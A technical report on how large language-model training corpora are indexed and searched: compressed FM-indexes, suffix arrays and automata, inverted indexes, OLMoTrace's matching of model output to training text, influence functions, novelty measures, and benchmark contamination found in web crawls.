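To show the text around a match, the computer has to find the row for a given position. The inverse suffix array lists the row for each position, and the index also keeps a sample of this array. Suppose the sample covers positions 0, 3 and 6, which are in rows 4, 2 and 0, and the computer has to show the match "ana" at position 1 with one letter on either side. It starts from position 6, the nearest sampled position after the passage, and steps back through rows 0, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 3. The transform has a, n, a, n, a and b in those rows. The first a lies outside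 the passage, and the other five letters, reversed, spell "banan".

Stepping back from the end mark to the first letter would rebuild the whole text, so the index can be searched without a separate copy of the text.

### Compressing the transform

The transform has as many letters as the text, so it saves no space until the software compresses it. A Huffman code gives more common letters shorter codes. "annb$aa" has three a's, two n's, one b and one $, so a can be 0, n can be 10, b can be 110 and $ can be 111. The seven letters then take 13 bits, compared with 56 at one byte each. But if the codes were written one after another, the computer would have to decode everything above a row to count the n's above it.

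A wavelet tree stores the same 13 bits in an order that makes counting fast:

- The first string holds the first bit of every letter's code: 0111100.
- The second holds the next bit for the four letters whose codes begin with 1, which are n, n, b and $: 0011.
- The third holds the last bit for b and $: 01.

To count the n's in rows 0 to 3, the computer looks at the first four bits of the first string, 0111. They contain three 1s, so it looks at the first three bits of the second string, 001. Those three bits contain two 0s, so there are two n's. Running totals stored at intervals let the computer count the 1s in a very long string without reading from the start.

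Xu and colleagues report that the compressed transform takes about 2.1 bits per byte of text on their corpora, or 0.26 times the size of the text. They attribute this to symbol frequencies, but that can't be the whole explanation. The transform rearranges the letters without changing how often each occurs, and a code based only on letter frequencies needs between four and five bits per letter of ordinary English.

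The rest of the saving probably comes from how sorting groups the letters. Suffixes that begin with "he " are next to each other, and most have a t before them, so the transform contains long runs of t. Those runs become runs of identical bits in the wavelet tree, and software can compress these runs further.

### How infini-gram mini reaches 0.44

Infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of its inverse. At five bytes per entry, these samples add 5/32 + 5/64 = 0.23 bytes for each byte of text, about half of the index. Across all 83 terabytes of text, the index is 0.44 times the size of the text. This figure excludes metadata, which the system compresses and makes searchable in a similar way.

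A sparser sample would save space but lengthen the walk to each position. By the same arithmetic, keeping half as many entries would reduce the multiplier to about 0.32 and roughly double the number of steps. Xu and colleagues give 0.26 as the limit when the samples become negligible, but subtracting 0.23 from 0.44 suggests a limit nearer 0.21.

### Building it

Building the compressed index still requires sorting every suffix to get the transform. Infini-gram mini does this with code adapted from infini-gram, but it sorts bytes instead of tokens, so it has nearly four times as many suffixes to sort.

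The rest of the system comes largely from SDSL, a library of compressed data structures that nobody had maintained for almost ten years, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). SDSL ran every build step on a single thread, and took 5,847 seconds and 75 gigabytes of memory on an 8.7-gigabyte file. The new version took 324 seconds and 24 gigabytes.

The memory saving probably matters more than the eighteenfold speedup. Xu and colleagues used shards of at most 700 gigabytes and machines with 2 tebibytes of memory. A 700-gigabyte shard would need 6 terabytes of memory at SDSL's rate, but at the new rate it needs about 1.9 terabytes, which just fits.

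The table shows how many hours each step took for one shard of three corpora:

| Step | The Pile (653 GB) | DCLM-baseline (667 GB) | Common Crawl, January 2025 (654 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the suffixes and derive the transform | 11.6 | 8.2 | 15.5 |
| List the alphabet | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Build the wavelet tree | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Sample the suffix array | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sample the inverse | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
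| Total | 15.7 | 12.1 | 18.9 |

Sorting takes 68% to 82% of the build time and accounts for nearly all the difference between the corpora. Xu and colleagues attribute the Pile's slower sorting to repetition, since over 60% of its documents are duplicates. Repetition may also explain why the unfiltered crawl took even longer to sort. The other four steps take 3.4 to 4.1 hours per shard, so even instant sorting would make the whole build only 3 to 5.5 times faster.

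Indexing all 83 terabytes of text took 98.8 days of work for one machine with 128 virtual processors. Most of the text, 65 terabytes, came from seven Common Crawl releases published between January and July 2025. The builders split the text into 137 independent shards, so 137 such machines could have finished in 19 hours.

Indexing DCLM-baseline alone took 12.6 machine-days. An infini-gram index of its tokens would take about 38 hours to build, an eighth as long, at the rate Khan and Pandey measured on C4, though they used a different server.

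Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing the full petabyte of Common Crawl would take 1,500 shards and 1,200 machine-days. At the rate of the seven crawls they indexed, 1.3 machine-days per terabyte, it would take about 1,300 machine-days. The finished index would be about 440 terabytes. Storing it would cost $35,000 a month at the $80 per terabyte used in Liu's estimate, compared with about $160,000 for an infini-gram index.

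### What the compression costs in speed

Xu and colleagues timed queries on disks rated at 80,000 random reads a second, the same rate as OLMoTrace's. They averaged 100 queries drawn from each corpus. The table gives the times in seconds:

| Task | The Pile (2 shards) | DCLM-baseline (25 shards) | Common Crawl, January 2025 (15 shards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a 1-byte string | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
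| Count 10 bytes | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Count 50 bytes | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Count 100 bytes | 0.70 | 2.86 | 1.64 |
| Count 1,000 bytes | 4.8 | 25.5 | 8.0 |
| Retrieve 100 bytes of text | 0.73 | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| Retrieve 3,000 bytes of text | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Each byte of the query adds a step, and each step reads scattered parts of the wavelet tree. The steps must run in order because each one needs the block of rows found by the one before. A one-byte query is fast because it needs only the short list of where each symbol's rows begin. The developers attribute the longer query times for DCLM-baseline to its larger number of shards, which increases the total number of reads.

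On the Pile, infini-gram counted strings of 10, 20 and 100 bytes in 13 or 14 milliseconds. Infini-gram mini took 106, 182 and 696 milliseconds, or 8, 13 and 54 times as long. Someone checking one sentence can wait a second or two, but checking a million 50-byte strings against DCLM-baseline, one after another, would take 20 days.

Retrieving text is slow because the computer rebuilds it letter by letter. Infini-gram mini divides long passages into up to ten pieces and rebuilds them at the same time, so retrieving 3,000 bytes takes only a little over twice as long as retrieving 100. Infini-gram copies the same passage straight from its token array in milliseconds.

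Searches for terms that occur near each other become impractical, because they require the position of every match. "University of Washington" occurs 2.3 million times in RedPajama, and infini-gram can read all the positions from 12 megabytes of neighbouring pointers. In an FM-index with infini-gram mini's sampling, finding each position would take about 32 steps of roughly two reads each. At 80,000 reads a second, listing all the positions would take over half an hour.

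Infini-gram mini needs very little memory because it leaves the index on disk. Loading every part of the index takes about 30 megabytes of memory and one virtual processor.

### An earlier compressed index

Koala, a 2023 index of OPT's public training data, was also an FM-index built with SDSL, and it covered 675 gigabytes after Vu and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents. That is far more than the 13.4 gigabytes that Xu and colleagues give for the largest FM-index of ordinary language before their own. Vu and colleagues built Koala's eleven parts on a single processor core in 6.4 days of computing time. The build needed memory equal to 2.5 times the size of the index, or about 900 gigabytes for the Reddit posts.

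Vu and colleagues say that such an index takes about as much space as the text compressed with bzip2, a common compression program, but the indexes they measured are much larger. They total 645 gigabytes, or 0.96 times the size of the deduplicated text, and the index for a collection of mathematics exercises is more than twice the size of its text.

A denser sample of the suffix array could explain the difference from infini-gram mini. Removing duplicates also leaves fewer repeats to compress. Koala returns only counts, so in principle it could omit the samples.

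### Using more space to search faster

Rusty-DAWG instead uses more space than a plain suffix array. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) introduces it to measure how much of a model's output repeats its training data. It stores the corpus as a compacted suffix automaton, a network of states joined by arrows that stand for stretches of text. The computer reads a query one token at a time and follows the matching arrows. If no arrow matches, it follows a special link to a state for a shorter suffix of what it has read so far.

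For each token in the query, the search then gives the longest string ending there that occurs in the corpus, and how often it occurs. In their example, the corpus is "hello$world$", the query is "lloyd" and each letter is a token. The lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1: "l", "ll" and "llo" all occur, no string ending in "y" does, and "d" occurs but "yd" does not. The search time depends on the length of the query but not on the size of the corpus.

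The arrows take up most of the space. The Pile's index has 0.97 arrows per token, at 26 bytes each, and takes 29 bytes per token in total, compared with 7 for infini-gram. Merrill and colleagues divided the Pile into 30 shards, each with a 327-gigabyte index, so the whole index takes 9.8 terabytes for 1.25 terabytes of text, or about 7.8 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues list its storage multiplier as 29, but that figure is bytes per token.

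Building those shards took 30 machines 24 hours. With the index on fairly slow disks, the system processed 100 to 1,000 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token document took one to ten seconds. The speed depended mainly on the disks, and Merrill and colleagues expect faster ones to help a lot. They also think a better way of storing the network could reduce its size considerably.

### Indexes of words

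An inverted index takes more space than an FM-index but lets users combine words freely in a search. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used an inverted index built with Elasticsearch to find documents containing a phrase and to combine phrases with AND, OR and NOT. Xu and colleagues say that this index covers 35 terabytes of text.

The 35 terabytes seem to be the total size of the ten corpora that the project analysed, about 6.3 trillion tokens, not the size of the Elasticsearch index. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) say in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* that their index of 8.6 trillion tokens is four times as large as the project's, which would put the project's index at about 2 trillion tokens.

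The project's other tool has no index. It collects statistics in one pass through the whole corpus, which suits questions that don't start from a known string, such as which 10-grams are most common. (In the Pile, the most common is a row of ten hyphens.) To save memory, it keeps the counts in a fixed-size table where different strings can share an entry, so some counts may be too high. Finding the most common 10-grams in C4 took almost nine hours on a machine with 224 processors and cost about $83.

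Elazar and colleagues warn that Elasticsearch was not designed for text collections this large, that indexing them can take a few days and that keeping the index online is expensive. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues later used a Swiss supercomputer to index over half of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open model. They chose Elasticsearch because it can find approximate matches as well as exact ones.

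On their system, adding a document requires two storage accesses of about 50 microseconds each, which limits indexing to roughly 10,000 documents a second, however short the documents are. At that rate, indexing the 3.16 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data would take nearly four days.

Inverted indexes can also be fast when the user wants the most relevant documents instead of every occurrence. *Unearthing Large Scale Domain-Specific Knowledge from Public Corpora* (2024) describes an Elasticsearch index of cleaned Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2023 that answers a query within 100 milliseconds. *GAIA Search* (2023) describes indexes that cover 3.5 billion documents in 5.55 terabytes and rank the documents by how well their words match the query.

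The ROOTS Search Tool covered the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train BLOOM, with a Lucene index for approximate searches and a suffix array for exact ones. Ruckdeschel and colleagues report that people can now use this tool or the index from *What's In My Big Data?* only if they host it themselves.

### Which index suits which job

The sizes in this table are multiples of the raw text. The figure for two indexes together is an estimate.

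| Job | Suitable index | Size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and locate many exact strings, or find terms near each other | Suffix array over tokens (infini-gram) | about 2 | Needs a lot of fast disk |
| Check a modest number of strings against the largest possible corpus | FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 0.44 | Takes seconds for long strings and can't practically combine terms |
| Find the longest match ending at every token of a document | Suffix automaton (Rusty-DAWG) | about 7.8 | Takes the most space |
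| Find documents by topic, by approximate wording or by combinations of words | Inverted index (Elasticsearch, Lucene) | about 2 | Slow for long phrases made up of common words |
| Offer both exact and approximate search | Suffix array plus inverted index (ROOTS Search Tool) | about 4 | Two indexes to build and host |
| Collect statistics about a whole corpus once | No index, one pass through the text | 0 | Every new question needs another pass |

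## How can a model's whole response be matched to its training data?

A response several hundred tokens long seldom occurs whole in the training data, but pieces of it usually do. OLMoTrace finds these pieces by searching the suffix array once from each token of the response and measuring how far the text from that token onward matches the training data. It then highlights the least common matches and shows training documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in April 2025 as a button in its Playground, a public site for trying its models.

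*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) lists the three models that the tool covered at launch: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly all of them pre-training text. Only 1.6 billion are post-training data, the example conversations and preferred answers that turn a raw model into an assistant.

OLMoTrace has also covered the Olmo 3 family since its release in November 2025, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025). Ai2 added two Olmo 3.1 models to the Playground that December without stating whether the tool works with them, and it doesn't seem to have published a full list of supported models since. Olmo 3 was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so at 7 bytes per token its index needs at least 42 terabytes, slightly more than the original system's disks hold. Any company could run the same software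 on its own models without releasing their training data, because only the operator needs it.

### The five steps

1. Find every maximal matching span in the response.
2. Keep the spans least likely to arise by chance.
3. Fetch up to 10 passages from the training data for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlight, and merge passages that come from the same document.
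5. Rank the documents by how well they fit the prompt and the response.

To count in the first step, a span must occur in the training data, start and end at word boundaries, and contain no full stop or line break except at its end. It also can't be part of a longer span that meets these conditions. So no span is longer than a sentence. If a model copies a whole paragraph, OLMoTrace reports a series of separate sentences, and the user has to notice that they all come from one document.

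In the second step, the software multiplies the training-data frequencies of each span's tokens and ranks the span with the lowest product first. Four words that each make up one token in 100,000 give 10⁻²⁰, while eight words that each make up one in 100 give 10⁻¹⁶, so the four-word span ranks first despite being half as long. The software keeps only one span for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 spans for a response of 458 tokens, so a phrase without a highlight may still occur in the training data.

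The last step ranks documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula. BM25 scores a document by how many of the query's words the document contains, and gives more weight to words that few of the other documents contain. The query is the user's prompt and the model's response together. The software sorts the documents into three levels of relevance and colours each highlight by the level of its most relevant document.

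### One search per starting point

The first step takes most of the computation. A 458-token response contains about 105,000 different spans, and looking up each one would take 21 minutes at 12 milliseconds per search. Finding the longest match starting at each token by trying different lengths would take up to nine searches per token, or about 50 seconds in all. Liu and colleagues reduced this to one search per token.

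The software searches for the text from the chosen token to the end of the response. That text almost never occurs in full, so the binary search ends between the two rows of the suffix array where the text would belong. The software compares the text with the suffixes just above and below that place. The suffix that shares more opening tokens with the text gives its longest match in the corpus.

Because the suffixes are sorted, checking the rows directly above and below the query's position is enough to find the longest match for its opening tokens. If a suffix further up shared its first five tokens with the query, every suffix between them would start with the same five, including the one directly above the query. The same is true of the rows below.

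Take a corpus of two documents, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on a rug", and a response that reads "the dog sat on the mat". With each word as one token, the searches give these results:

| Search text | Suffix above | Suffix below | Longest match | Last word matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog sat on the mat | the dog sat on a rug | the mat | the dog sat on | 4th |
| dog sat on the mat | dog sat on a rug | mat | dog sat on | 4th |
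| sat on the mat | found in full | | sat on the mat | 6th |
| on the mat | found in full | | on the mat | 6th |
| the mat | found in full | | the mat | 6th |
| mat | found in full | | mat | 6th |

The software then removes matches that lie inside longer ones. It goes down the list once and keeps a match only if it ends later in the response than the one before. That leaves "the dog sat on" and "sat on the mat". A single pass is enough because no match ends earlier than the one before it. If "the dog sat on" occurs in the corpus, so does "dog sat on".

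The two remaining spans overlap. If the second step kept both, OLMoTrace would merge them and highlight the whole sentence, although neither document contains all of it. Liu warns users about this. Clicking on a highlight shows which document contains which part.

With a sharded index, the software runs each search in every shard and takes the longest match. A second search then finds everywhere that match occurs, but it mostly uses pages that the first search has just read from disk.

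### How fast it is

The production system runs on 64 virtual processors and needs no graphics processor. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations between their own staff and OLMo models, and found that they took an average of 4.46 seconds for a 458-token response.

That is close to the 5.5 seconds predicted from the number of disk reads, which suggests that disk reads limit the speed. The searches for different tokens are independent, so faster disks should shorten the wait almost in proportion.

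### How relevant the documents are

A matching phrase can come from a document about something else. To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues asked a human expert to rate the relevance of the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a passage on heart attack symptoms would score 0, a passage on cancer in general 1, a passage on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and a passage on a symptom of breast cancer 3. The researchers counted documents that scored 2 or 3 as relevant.

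The expert rated an early version of the tool and judged 63.0% of the first-ranked documents relevant, and 46.2% of the top five. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the same version and gave 62.2% and 47.0%. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, so the team used GPT-4o to judge each later change:

| Change to OLMoTrace | First document relevant | Top five relevant | Average score of top five |
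|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 62.2% | 47.0% | 1.28 |
| Stop discarding spans that occur more than 10 times | 57.1% | 49.4% | 1.37 |
| Rank spans by token frequency instead of length | 64.3% | 52.9% | 1.44 |
| Compare 500 tokens around each match instead of 100 | 62.2% | 54.5% | 1.49 |
| Include the user's prompt in the comparison (final version) | 63.3% | 55.1% | 1.50 |

Ranking spans by token frequency raised the share of first-listed documents that were relevant by seven percentage points, or seven conversations out of 98. All the changes together raised that share by only one conversation, and most of the improvement was in documents further down the list. The team seems to have tuned the tool on the same conversations it used for the final score, and no human rated the final version. Even by these figures, more than a third of the first-listed documents are off the subject.

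When the programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself, OLMoTrace matched phrases in the answer to documents that weren't relevant. Conference biographies use stock phrases that appear in thousands of other people's biographies.

A document can also be on the right subject without being the source of the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests this more directly, using code snippets whose true source is known and whose variable names have been changed. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. The scale has 100 points and gives higher scores for ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other files share.

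### A match and a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of the response or as evidence that it is true. OLMoTrace can't show why a model gave a response, but Ai2 claimed it could when announcing Olmo 3, writing that with the tool "you can see not only what the model is doing, but why".

The best case for the stronger claim is an error that Ai2 traced itself. OLMo 2 13B gave users a knowledge cutoff of August 2023, although its pre-training data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for the 32B model. The 13B model very plausibly learned the date from those examples, since the phrase is specific and post-training trains a model to describe itself. But Liu writes only that the model "may have learned" the date there. Confirming it would require training the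 same model again without those examples and asking it for its cutoff.

Other matches are much weaker evidence. In one of Liu's examples, a model solving a competition problem calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The full calculation occurs several times in the training data, so the model could have memorised it. It could also have learned to do such sums from thousands of others, and would then have written the same line without those documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* overstates what text matching can do when it describes it as a way to find out whether a model used rote memorisation, because a match is consistent with both explanations.

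If the only question is whether a model has memorised a passage, the model's own probabilities are better evidence. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) uses the opening line of the first *Harry Potter* book as an example. The line's first few words could continue in many ways that are good English, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gives an overwhelmingly high probability to the continuation in the book. Nothing about English explains such a high probability, so the model must have memorised the line.

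Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. In the basic version, the influence of a document on a response is

−∇M(response)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

The rightmost term, ∇L(document), describes how error on the document changes with the model's parameters, and so how training on the document would move them. H describes how sharply error on the whole training set rises when the parameters move in each direction, and its inverse reduces movement in the directions where that error rises most sharply. ∇M(response) converts the resulting movement into a change in the model's error on the response. A negative result means that giving the document more weight in training would make the response more likely.

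A training document can influence a response without sharing any of its wording. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a model translates a short passage about playing frisbee with a dog from English into Chinese. One of the most influential training documents is a set of English sentences about a singer's career, each followed by a poor Chinese translation. A text search for the model's Chinese sentences would not be expected to return this document.

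Influence functions require a lot of computation and memory. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 32 billion parameters it has about 10²¹ entries. Approximations make it far smaller. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, one common method stores 50 million numbers instead of 625 trillion. But influence functions would still require calculating ∇L for each of 3.2 billion documents, and Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for training data of this size. Calculating ∇L only for the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves would be feasible, but it would leave out every document like the one about the singer.

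Influence scores are also only estimates. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the basic formula works poorly in practice, partly because it assumes training has reached a point where the model's error can't fall any further, which is rarely true. Newer versions drop that assumption, but their estimation errors can still build up over a training run, and results vary between runs that differ only in data order.

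Open training data also allows other kinds of tracing. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual post-training examples and then tested targeted fixes. Testing a fix comes much closer to proving a cause than finding a match does. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reported that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence on a model's ability to reason about social situations. A search for an exact string could not have produced this finding, because it is about a kind of text.

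### How much of what models write is new

Researchers can also match whole responses to measure how much of a model's writing repeats its training data. They need to compare the result with human writing, because new documents written by people also consist largely of short phrases that someone has used before.

Merrill and colleagues made the comparison in 2024 with Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the Pile. They first tried the Pile's own validation set as the human text, but a quarter of its documents shared a string of at least 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% occurred there in full. They turned instead to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. They took 500 human documents and 500 documents that the largest model had written without a prompt, each up to 1,000 tokens long, and counted the n-grams that occur nowhere in the Pile:

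| Length of n-gram | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model's short phrases were slightly more original than people's, but its long ones were less original. About 7% of its 10-token strings came from the Pile, compared with 2% for the human writers. The longest copied string was 376 tokens in the model's text and 66 in the human text. McCoy and colleagues had earlier found the opposite for short phrases, in smaller models trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

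Many of the copied strings were boilerplate. One was the start of the Apache software licence, which occurs 45,000 times in the Pile, and another was a list of Linux sound libraries that occurs 213,000 times. Human programmers paste in the same text, but the human sample had no code, so some of the gap may come from what the model wrote about rather than from a greater tendency to copy.

Larger models copied more. The longest match ending at each token averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 4.7 for human text and 6.2 for the largest model. Every model with at least a billion parameters was above the human average, and every smaller model was below it.

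The way the software picks each token affected copying more than the size of the model did. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely tokens. Lowering it from the standard 1 to 0.5 cut the share of new 10-token strings from 93% to 71% and raised the average match length from 6.2 tokens to 14.2. A measurement of how much a model copies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

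*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) compares text with the web instead of one model's training data, so it can include models whose data is closed. Its Creativity Index gives a text a higher score when less of it can be rebuilt from pieces that already exist online. Lu and colleagues found that Hemingway and other distinguished authors score higher than other human writers. When used to detect machine-written text, the index beat DetectGPT, the strongest earlier detector that needs no training examples, by 30.2%, and did better than the best trained detector on five of six kinds of text.

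None of these measurements shows whether the new text is good, because a random string of words would score as highly original on all of them. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) therefore compares n-gram novelty with human judgements, using infini-gram and the training data of the OLMo models. It counts an expression as creative only if readers find that it makes sense and suits its context, as well as being new.

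Exact matches can't show that a model has copied an idea. Small changes in punctuation prevent a match, so exact-match counts of copied text are minimums, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, and the percentages of new text are maximums.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses the same kind of count to argue that models do more than recombine their training text. Models had to apply the rules of invented languages, and the researchers used infini-gram on eight corpora to measure how much of each correct answer followed patterns in existing text. The further a rule departed from ordinary word order and spelling, the less the correct answer resembled what an n-gram model would predict. A model that gets such an answer right can't have copied it from those corpora, but they may not include everything it was trained on.

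## How much benchmark material do these indexes find in web text?

Web text contains a large part of some benchmarks and almost nothing of others. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to search for 24 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare language models. In DCLM-baseline they found 27.7% of the questions they checked from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, but none of the programming tasks in HumanEval. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training text, with or without the answers, benchmark contamination. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

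### The 50-character test

A search for a whole question would miss any copy with one character changed, so Xu and colleagues search for pieces of it. They take every 50-character piece that starts at the beginning of a word and calculate the share of these pieces that occur in the corpus. They call the question clean if the share is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. Meta used the same thresholds, with different names for the categories, in its report on Llama 2.

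Take an invented question, "Which gas do green plants take in from the air to make their own food?" It has 70 characters, so only five pieces fit:

1. "Which gas do green plants take in from the air to "
2. "gas do green plants take in from the air to make t"
3. "do green plants take in from the air to make their"
4. "green plants take in from the air to make their ow"
5. "plants take in from the air to make their own food"

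If the only copy on the web begins with "What" instead of "Which", four of the five pieces match, so the question is dirty at 80%. A copy without the word "green" matches only the last piece, so the question is suspicious at 20%. A copy with "from air" instead of "from the air" matches none of them, so the question counts as clean.

A 50-character piece of English is only about 13 tokens, so a single piece may well match by accident. But a long question has dozens of pieces, and 80% of them would hardly ever match by accident. The matching pieces don't have to come from the same page.

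The team searches for the questions, not the answers, because an answer may be just a number or a short phrase. For tests that ask about a passage, it searches for the passage. If a test has more than 1,000 entries, the team checks a random 1,000.

### What the searches found

The team publishes its results in an online bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. For 11 of the 24 benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of dirty entries found in the Pile and in DCLM-baseline, and the lowest and highest percentages found in six monthly Common Crawl releases from January to June 2025.

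| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Lowest 2025 crawl | Highest 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 33.0 (February) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1 | 11.9 (January) |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 | 13.5 (January) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 30.2 (February) |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 8.2 (June) |
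| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 (May) |
| MGSM (school maths, translated) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 72.8 (May) |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.0 (April and May) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 (June) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 (February to April) |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 (June) |

The 40.1% for SQuAD is less alarming than it looks, because its passages are Wikipedia paragraphs, which any large collection of web text is likely to contain. The model also gets the passage during the test, and the team didn't search for the questions about it.

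AIME 2024 and GPQA are newer than the text in the Pile, which ends in 2020, and in DCLM-baseline, which ends in 2022, so they could not have any matches there. MMLU also dates from 2020, but 13.2% of its sampled questions are in the Pile. MMLU was compiled from questions freely available online, so many of these matches are probably the original questions rather than copies of the test.

Some figures jump from month to month. The dirty share of GSM8K rose from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May, then fell to 7.3% in June, probably because the May crawl included one or a few pages containing most of the test set. The March figures also suggest that matches can come from a few pages. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems and their translations. In March, 89 of those 250 problems were dirty, but the team found only 69 dirty problems in a sample of 1,000 from all 1,319 in GSM8K. A sample of that size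 would include about 67 of the 89, so nearly all the March matches were among the 250 problems that MGSM shares with GSM8K.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 10% in January is three problems and 40% in April and May is twelve. Training sets usually draw on many crawls, and a question needs to be in only one of them to end up in the training data. The highest figure in each row therefore matters more to a developer than the average.

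The results also depend on the 80% threshold. HellaSwag had no dirty questions in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of the 1,000 that the team checked were suspicious. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, also had no dirty problems in the January crawl, but 188 of its 880 were suspicious. Some of these partial matches may be stock wording, which programming problems often share.

The published figures don't always agree. For GSM8K in the January crawl, the contamination rate is 5.5% in the paper's summary table, 7.6% (76 of 1,000 problems) in its detailed table and 5.0% in the bulletin. For ARC-Challenge in DCLM-baseline, it is 32.6% in the summary table and 34.1% (341 of 1,000) in the detailed one. The team may have drawn a new sample for each count, which could explain the small gap for ARC-Challenge but not the one for GSM8K, because two samples of 1,000 from 1,319 problems would rarely differ by more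 than one percentage point. None of these differences changes which tests are heavily contaminated.

The team seems to have stopped updating the bulletin. It says on the page that it will add new crawls regularly, but in August 2026 the table still ended with June 2025. The team had already indexed the July 2025 crawl but hadn't added it.

### Whether the answers are there too

To find out whether the answers were on the same pages, Xu and colleagues took the rarest matching piece of each dirty entry and retrieved a passage that contained it, with 400 characters on either side. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the passages into four types. The shares are:

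| Type of match | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

By this count, the answer was near the question in 64% to 85% of cases. The true share could be higher, because quizzes often put the answers at the bottom of the page, more than 400 characters away. It could also be lower, because GPT-4o-mini was told to choose the first type if the question and the correct choice both appeared. A page that lists all four options meets that condition even if it doesn't mark which one is correct.

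Unrelated matches came from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a common-sense test, matched a line in a conversation about something else.

The pages show several ways that test questions get onto the web. Some questions were online before they became part of a benchmark. AIME problems appear on a website for competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, a programming test, uses real problems from public software projects. Blog posts and research papers also quote sample questions, as one blogger did with GPQA. Other questions are reused in new datasets. Most of the GSM8K matches that the team examined came from a dataset that pairs the problems with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models notice the errors, so a model could train on that page without seeing a correct answer.

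### A crawl is not a training set

These percentages describe web text, which developers filter before training on it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a scan of all the models' training data against 208 benchmarks. The developers removed 88,625 documents. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of the documents contained matches. But the developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so questions from the other 190 may still be in the data.

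A small share of documents can contain a much larger share of a test. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed about 0.09% of the samples, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. Reporting only the percentage of documents removed can therefore make contamination look much rarer than reporting the percentage of questions found.

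Filters that look for matching strings also miss paraphrases. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased GPQA material got into the training data of its model, Soofi S. The model's GPQA score rose slowly during training, and the developers couldn't tell the rise from a real improvement.

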